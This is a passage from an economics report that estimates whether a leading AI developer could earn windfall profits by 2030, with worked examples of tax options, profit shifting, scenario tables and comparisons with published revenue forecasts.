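Governments can compel payment, but the amount they collect depends on what they tax. Suppose one company owns all the data centres in the earlier example, in which $1 trillion is invested at a required return of 8%, or $80 billion a year. The company makes a profit of $100 billion on revenue of $300 billion in a good year, and $60 billion on $260 billion in a bad year. Investors value it at 12.5 times its profit. The rates are examples, except for 21%, the US federal corporate tax rate.

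| Measure | Collected in the good year | Collected in the bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax, 21% of profit | $21 billion | $12.6 billion |
| Excess-profits tax, 50% of profit above $80 billion | $10 billion | $0 |
| Levy on AI use, 5% of revenue | $15 billion | $13 billion |
| Wealth tax on the owners, 2% of market value | $25 billion | $15 billion |
| Public fund with 10% of the shares | $10 billion | $6 billion |

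A levy on AI use is the easiest to collect, because sales are simpler to measure than profits and a country can tax them even if the developer is foreign. Who pays the levy depends on competition. In the earlier contract review example, the review costs $10 to supply with AI and $100 if a person does it. A lone seller already charging $100 can't raise its price, so a $3 levy comes out of its profit. If competition has pushed the price down to $10, sellers have to charge $13 to cover the levy, and the law firm pays it.

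A levy on tokens would fall hardest on the leaders' cheapest competitors. A charge of 10 cents per million tokens would add 77% to the average price businesses pay for open models, but only 14% to the price of closed ones. A levy on revenue would avoid this imbalance.

In its June economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) named levies on AI use, higher capital gains taxes and consumption taxes as possible sources of revenue, but said it wasn't ready to advocate any of them. These options are for its most severe scenario, in which unemployment exceeds historical peaks. Anthropic points out that governments tax work much more heavily than capital, so a shift of income from workers to owners would shrink tax revenue as a share of the economy just as more people needed support.

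Wealth taxes apply to fortunes that have not yet produced any income, which is also their main difficulty. A 2% tax on a founder's $23 billion stake would come to $460 million a year, even if the company had never paid a dividend and the founder couldn't yet sell the shares. The bill would also depend on the day of the valuation. Anthropic's share price, for example, fell by about a fifth in its first three days of trading, from $111.50 at the first trade to $87.64 at the third day's close. The founder wouldn't need cash if the government accepted payment in shares.

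Two votes in 2025 suggest that such taxes are difficult to pass. In October the French National Assembly rejected a minimum tax of 2% a year on fortunes above €100 million, and in November 78% of Swiss voters rejected a 50% tax on inheritances above 50 million francs. Neither proposal concerned AI, and opinion could change if a few AI companies became far richer.

Public ownership gives a government part of the gain without requiring it to calculate profit or collect a yearly tax. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a US sovereign wealth fund, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Norway's fund, which invests the country's oil income, already held more than $1 trillion when O'Keefe and colleagues wrote.

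How a public fund gets its shares matters more than how many it holds. Buying 5% of Anthropic at the first day's closing price would have cost about $88 billion, and that price already reflected investors' hopes of a windfall. The public would gain only if Anthropic did better than those investors expected. If the state took the shares without paying, the public would gain from the start, but investors might put less money into the next company for fear that the state would take shares in that one too.

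Anthropic's framework supports a related idea, individual investment accounts for all Americans, which the government could fund partly with shares in AI companies. The accounts would need to start early, because they take years to grow. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts couldn't replace the income of people who lose their jobs in the near future.

### Why a tax on rent distorts least

A tax that takes only part of the rent gives owners no reason to move their money, because they still earn more than they need to keep it where it is. Suppose the data-centre company is considering a $100 billion expansion that would earn $9 billion a year, and its owners need at least $8 billion a year to go ahead. A corporate tax of 21% on the full return would leave them $7.1 billion, which is too little for them to build. If the tax were instead 50% of only the $1 billion above what they need, they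 would keep $8.5 billion and still build.

A corporate tax works much like a tax on rent if companies can deduct the full cost of equipment immediately, as US companies have been able to do again since Congress changed the law in 2025. On $100 billion of equipment, the deduction saves the company $21 billion in tax on its other profits, so its owners put in only $79 billion of their own money. Their after-tax profit of $7.1 billion is then a 9% return, the same as without the tax. The rule doesn't help a developer with no profits to deduct the cost from, and it doesn't cover most buildings.

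To measure rent, the tax office has to know the return that owners need, which company accounts don't show. If the data-centre company's owners needed 8% but the tax office assumed 5%, it would treat $50 billion of the $100 billion profit as excess instead of $20 billion, and the tax would discourage ordinary investment.

An excess-profits tax can overtax risky investments if it counts only the ones that succeed. Suppose investors put $10 billion into each of ten developers. Nine fail, and the tenth pays back $120 billion. The survivor seems to have earned a large rent, but the investors together made only 20%. If the state took half of the survivor's $110 billion gain and ignored the nine failures, the investors' combined profit of $20 billion would become a loss of $35 billion. Under a fair excess-profits tax, the state therefore has to share losses as well as gains, for example by refunding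 part of the losses.

### Moving the profit abroad

A developer can move its profit to another country without moving any staff or data centres. It transfers the rights to its model to a subsidiary in a country with a 5% tax and pays the subsidiary a licence fee. If the fee moves $80 billion of a $100 billion profit, the total tax falls from $21 billion to $8.2 billion. Tax authorities are supposed to compare such fees with what unrelated companies would pay, but nobody sells the rights to a leading model on an open market, so they have little to compare the fees with.

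A worldwide minimum tax would limit the saving. More than 130 countries agreed on a 15% minimum in 2021, which would raise the tax bill in this example to $16.2 billion. But in June 2025 the G7 group of rich countries agreed to exempt companies with American parents from the minimum tax's two main rules, and most of the leading AI developers are American.

Chips and power stations are harder to move once built, which may make taxation easier in the long run, although a company can choose another country for its next ones. Growiec and colleagues conclude that once AI can do every essential task, software would no longer earn much, so only policies aimed at the ownership of physical capital, or the income from it, would reduce inequality.

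Countries without developers or much hardware of their own would still have trouble getting a share of the profits. In Growiec and colleagues' model, inequality within a country is the same whether foreigners or an autonomous AI keep the profits, because residents receive nothing in either case. Such a country could tax AI sales to its residents, but they might end up paying the tax through higher prices.

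### What is left for the owners

Pledges of shares come out of what the owners receive, not out of the company's profit before tax, so subtracting 20% of shares and 21% tax as if they were one deduction of 41% takes too much. The last factor in the windfall calculation is

fraction left = (1 − clause payment) × (1 − tax rate) × (1 − share of the company pledged).

If a company pays a 21% tax, has 20% of its shares pledged and hasn't signed the Windfall Clause, private owners keep 63% of its profit (0.79 × 0.80). If the company moved most of its profit abroad, as in the example, and only the fund's 5% ever reached charity, they would keep 87%. If it had signed the clause, earned profits equal to 2% of world output and could deduct its payment from taxable profit, they would keep 57%.

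This range is narrow compared with the uncertainty about what developers can charge, but it depends on tax law staying the same. The United States taxed excess profits at rates of up to 95% during the Second World War, and a similar rate would take more than all the pledges combined. O'Keefe and colleagues expect such a tax to be harder to pass once a company has windfall profits to spend on lobbying, but they also think mass unemployment and concentrated wealth could create immense political pressure for one.

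## Working the whole estimate for three scenarios

In the substantial scenario, AI makes the US economy 3.1% more productive by the start of 2030. Without AI, US GDP would be about $33.5 trillion a year in 2025 prices, so the gain is about $1.04 trillion. If AI sellers capture 20% of that gain, their profit is $208 billion. Developers get half of the profit, or $104 billion, and the leading developer gets 40% of the developers' share, or about $42 billion a year before tax. If sellers capture 2% instead of 20%, which is close to the historical average, the leader earns about $4 billion. (With the 2.9% productivity gain from Korinek and colleagues' worked example and 20% capture, the leader would earn $39 billion.)

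The three fractions in the table below are judgements, and they are the same in every scenario, so the scenarios differ only in the gain. A 20% capture rate is reasonable if about half of the gain comes from work that only the best model can do. Giving developers half of the profit is generous, since Anthropic's accounts for its two best quarters suggest a share of 18% to 37%.

The leader's 40% share is close to Anthropic's current share of generative AI sales. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $65 billion in July 2026, while the whole market's was about $175 billion in June, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). That gives Anthropic 37%, which is a slight overstatement because, when customers buy through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its own cut.

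The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world would produce about $98 trillion in 2030 if it grew at the same rate. Extending the estimate to these countries requires an assumption about adoption, and the table uses a productivity gain from AI half as large as in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that people could do about a third of US work tasks remotely, and assumes that such tasks make up about 20% of world GDP. Together these figures imply a share of about 15% outside the United States, a little under half the US level, which gives the assumption some support.

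| Start of 2030, in 2025 prices | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity gain | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| US gain from AI | $235 billion | $1.04 trillion | $4.49 trillion |
| Sellers' profit (20% of the gain) | $47 billion | $208 billion | $898 billion |
| Developers' profit (half of that) | $23 billion | $104 billion | $449 billion |
| Leader's profit, US sales only (40% of that) | $9 billion | $42 billion | $180 billion |
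| World gain from AI | $0.58 trillion | $2.56 trillion | $11.1 trillion |
| Leader's profit, worldwide | $23 billion | $102 billion | $442 billion |
| The same with a 2% capture rate | $2 billion | $10 billion | $44 billion |
| Windfall threshold, 1% of world output with AI | $1.33 trillion | $1.38 trillion | $1.58 trillion |
| Leader's worldwide profit as a share of world output | 0.02% | 0.07% | 0.28% |

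The leading company falls well short of a windfall in all three scenarios. It earns about as much as Saudi Aramco did in 2018 in the substantial scenario, and it earns more than Nvidia does now only in the extreme one. If owners keep 63% after tax and pledges, they receive about $64 billion in the substantial scenario and $280 billion in the extreme one.

Applying the same fractions to mid-2026 gives a rough check. The US gain was just under $100 billion a year at that point, which makes the world gain about $240 billion and the leader's profit nearly $10 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter profit, before its charges for matching donations, was about $6 billion at a yearly rate. The estimate is about right for the leader but too low for suppliers, since Nvidia's profit alone is larger than the entire estimated gain.

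The estimate also leaves out money that a developer takes from other companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects its advertising revenue to grow from $2.5 billion in 2026 to $100 billion in 2030, assuming 2.75 billion weekly users. At a 30% margin, that would be $30 billion of profit, more than the leader's entire profit in the modest scenario. Much of it would come from Google, Meta and other sellers of advertising, so it would raise the developer's profit without adding much to the gain from AI.

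### What it would take to reach 1% of world output

The threshold divided by the world gain is the fraction of the gain one firm would have to keep to earn a windfall. In the modest scenario, a firm that kept the whole gain would have less than half the threshold. In the substantial scenario it would need 54% of the gain, and in the extreme scenario 14%. The table shows the corresponding capture rates sellers would need.

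| Developers' part of the profit | Leader's share among developers | Capture rate needed, substantial | Capture rate needed, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | Impossible | 72% |
| 50% | 70% | Impossible | 41% |
| 80% | 40% | Impossible | 45% |
| 80% | 70% | 97% | 26% |
| 100% | 100% | 54% | 14% |

"Impossible" means that sellers would have to capture more than the whole gain.

A 97% capture rate is also impossible in practice. In the substantial scenario, AI cuts the cost of $100 of work to $64. If sellers captured 97% of that $36 saving, they would charge about $99. Few customers would reorganise their work to save $1, so most of the gain would never appear. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI sells at cost, so adding a high capture rate to their results overstates how much customers would use AI.

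High capture rates are easier to believe in the extreme scenario, where the same work costs only $45 with AI. At a capture rate of 41%, the price would be about $67, and customers would still save a third. A windfall by 2030 therefore requires something like the extreme scenario and a developer much more dominant than Anthropic is now.

The estimate for the extreme scenario depends heavily on the date. At the start of 2030, productivity is growing by 7.3% a year, compared with 1% without AI. Two more years at that pace would roughly double the gain and reduce the fraction that one firm would need to keep from 14% to about 8%.

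### Which factors matter most

The next table starts from the substantial scenario's $102 billion and changes one factor at a time. Every row shows profit before tax except the last, which shows what owners keep.

| Factor | Range | Result | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture rate | 2% to 60% | $10 billion to $307 billion | 30 |
| Gain from AI | Modest to extreme | $23 billion to $442 billion | 19 |
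| Leader's share among developers | 20% to 80% | $51 billion to $205 billion | 4 |
| Developers' part of sellers' profit | 18% to 70% | $37 billion to $143 billion | 4 |
| Effect abroad, compared with the US | 25% to 100% | $72 billion to $163 billion | 2.3 |
| Fraction left after tax and pledges | 57% to 87% | $58 billion to $89 billion | 1.5 |

The order of the first two rows depends on the ranges used. The low capture rate is close to Nordhaus's historical average, and the high one is the share that the profit-maximising monopolist in Lehr and Restrepo's model keeps in the long run. If the high rate were 30% instead of 60%, varying the capture rate would change the result 15-fold, less than varying the gain does.

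The gain is the product of several uncertain inputs. Between the modest and extreme scenarios, the share of tasks AI affects rises 2.5-fold, the share of those tasks' instances done with AI rises threefold, and the saving on each instance rises 2.7-fold. The capture rate is far more uncertain than any of these inputs. Economists have published many forecasts of AI's effect on output but very few of how much of the gain its sellers will keep, so better evidence on prices would probably improve a windfall estimate more than another GDP forecast.

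### Why one best guess is misleading

Multiplying the middle values gives $102 billion, which makes a windfall seem impossible. Suppose instead that the gain, the capture rate and the leader's share each have a 40% chance of being low, a 40% chance of being middle and a 20% chance of being high. The values are those in the table above, except that the middle value is 20% for the capture rate and 40% for the leader's share. Developers still get half the profit. The probabilities are invented to show the arithmetic.

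| How the factors vary | Average profit | Chance of a windfall |
|---|---|---|
| All three independently | $144 billion | 0.8% |
| Capture rate and leader's share together | $225 billion | 4% |
| All three together | $572 billion | 20% |

Each factor has the same range and odds in every row. Only the links between the factors change, and that change raises the chance of a windfall from less than 1% to 20%. In the second row, windfalls have a 4% chance of happening but account for nearly half of the average profit. The typical result is much lower than the average. If the factors are independent, the leader has about a one-half chance of earning $35 billion or less.

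The second row is the most realistic of the three, because a developer without serious rivals can charge more. It is less clear whether the gain would rise with the capture rate. Both could be high if automated research let one developer pull far ahead. But in the extreme scenario people use AI for 60% of the instances it can do, which is more likely if competition has made it cheap. A large gain would then go with a low capture rate, and a windfall would be less likely than in the second row.

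The 20% chance of the extreme scenario may also be too high. Anthropic reports that about 10% of the public gave answers in line with that scenario. A share of survey respondents isn't a probability, but using 10% would halve the chance of a windfall in the second row.

### How published scenarios compare

In October 2025, Epoch AI made a rough estimate using a similar chain. It supposed that OpenAI's products could make all remote-compatible work 10% more productive, which would be worth about $2.2 trillion a year, given world GDP of $110 trillion. If OpenAI captured 10% of that value, it would take in $220 billion a year.

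Epoch AI's estimated gain of $2.2 trillion is close to the $2.56 trillion world gain in the substantial scenario. Its $220 billion for one firm is revenue, which at a 30% margin would yield a profit of $66 billion, or 3% of the gain. The profit calculated here is $102 billion, or 4% of the gain. Epoch AI called its inputs speculative, and its calculation assumes that people would use AI for all the world's remote-compatible work. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined run-rate revenue of $105 billion, nearly half of the $220 billion.

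Goldman Sachs forecasts that Anthropic will make an operating profit of about $65 billion in 2030. That is between the modest and substantial results, and equals 2.5% of the substantial scenario's world gain. Reducing the developers' share of the profit from a half to a third would explain nearly all of the difference between the forecast and the substantial result, and would also fit Anthropic's recent accounts better.

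The best-known scenario of very fast progress includes surprisingly little profit. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a leading developer, OpenBrain, whose AI automates first coding and then AI research during 2027. Its *Compute Forecast* projects revenue for the leading company of $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027, with compute costs of $40 billion and $100 billion. That leaves $40 billion for other costs in 2027. If those costs took a third of revenue, as they did at Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, OpenBrain would lose about $7 billion.

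OpenBrain earns much less than the leader in the extreme scenario for two reasons. The forecast stops in 2027, before most of the economic gain would arrive, and OpenBrain spends 71 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, compared with 58 cents at Anthropic. A company in OpenBrain's position would accept low profits because it expects research to be worth far more later.

The revenue forecast has held up well. Anthropic will take in about $53 billion in 2026 if it keeps its October pace, more than the $45 billion in the forecast. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a review of its own scenario, found that OpenAI's 2025 revenue was also slightly ahead of the scenario, although quantitative measures of progress overall were moving at only about 65% of the predicted pace. Customers therefore paid more than expected for AI that was improving more slowly than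 expected, so forecasting revenue from capability alone is risky.

The same review found that the leading American company was at most about two months ahead of its rivals by the end of 2025, whereas Kokotajlo and colleagues had put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead. A smaller lead lowers both the capture rate and the leader's share. In the scenario, the leading company was also worth $2.5 trillion in 2026, about 45 times its run-rate revenue of $55 billion. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic was worth about 27 times its October run-rate revenue.

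FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* (2025) shows how OpenAI might reach run-rate revenue of about $95 billion by mid-2027, in line with AI 2027. Agents would bring in $62.6 billion of this by working as assistants, customer-service staff, analysts, programmers and researchers. The forecast depends on selling agents for "a significant fraction of worker salaries". If competition halved their price and customers didn't use them more, total revenue would fall to about $63 billion. You and Bye also consider agents, particularly coding agents, a likely cause of the 2026 surge in revenue.

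The highest figures come from extending growth rates. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* noted that AI companies' revenue was tripling every year, which would take it past hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. You and Bye calculate that if revenue kept tripling, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years, but they call this calculation very naive and don't offer it as a forecast.

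The substantial scenario can be used to test extrapolations of AI companies' revenue. In this scenario, AI completely takes over work that used to earn people in the United States 5.4% of national income. Because AI is cheaper, spending on that work falls by about a fifth, to 4.3% of GDP, or $1.6 trillion. Assuming the effect abroad is half as large as a share of GDP, the world total is about $3.8 trillion. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue tripled every year from August 2026, it would reach about $4.4 trillion by the start of 2030, more than the whole world spends on automated work in this scenario. Fees for AI that assists workers would add to the $3.8 trillion, but a forecaster who expects revenue to keep tripling until 2030 is in effect assuming an outcome closer to the extreme scenario.

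### A checklist for windfall estimates

- Count each gain once. Using the 8.3% rise in GDP in place of the 3.1% productivity gain makes the substantial estimate 2.7 times too large, because it counts the cost of new equipment as a benefit.
- Keep revenue and profit apart. Treating OpenBrain's $140 billion of revenue as profit would turn a probable loss into more than the leader earns in the substantial scenario.
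- Let prices fall as supply grows. If a developer sells ten times as much AI work, its revenue rises tenfold only if the price stays the same. With an elasticity of demand of 3, the price has to fall by more than half to sell that much, and revenue rises 4.6-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price has to fall by 99%, and revenue drops by 90%.
- Match the country to the threshold. Comparing the leader's $42 billion from US sales with 1% of world output leaves out $60 billion earned abroad. Applying the US productivity gain of 3.1% to the whole world makes the opposite mistake and raises the world gain from $2.6 trillion to $4.1 trillion.
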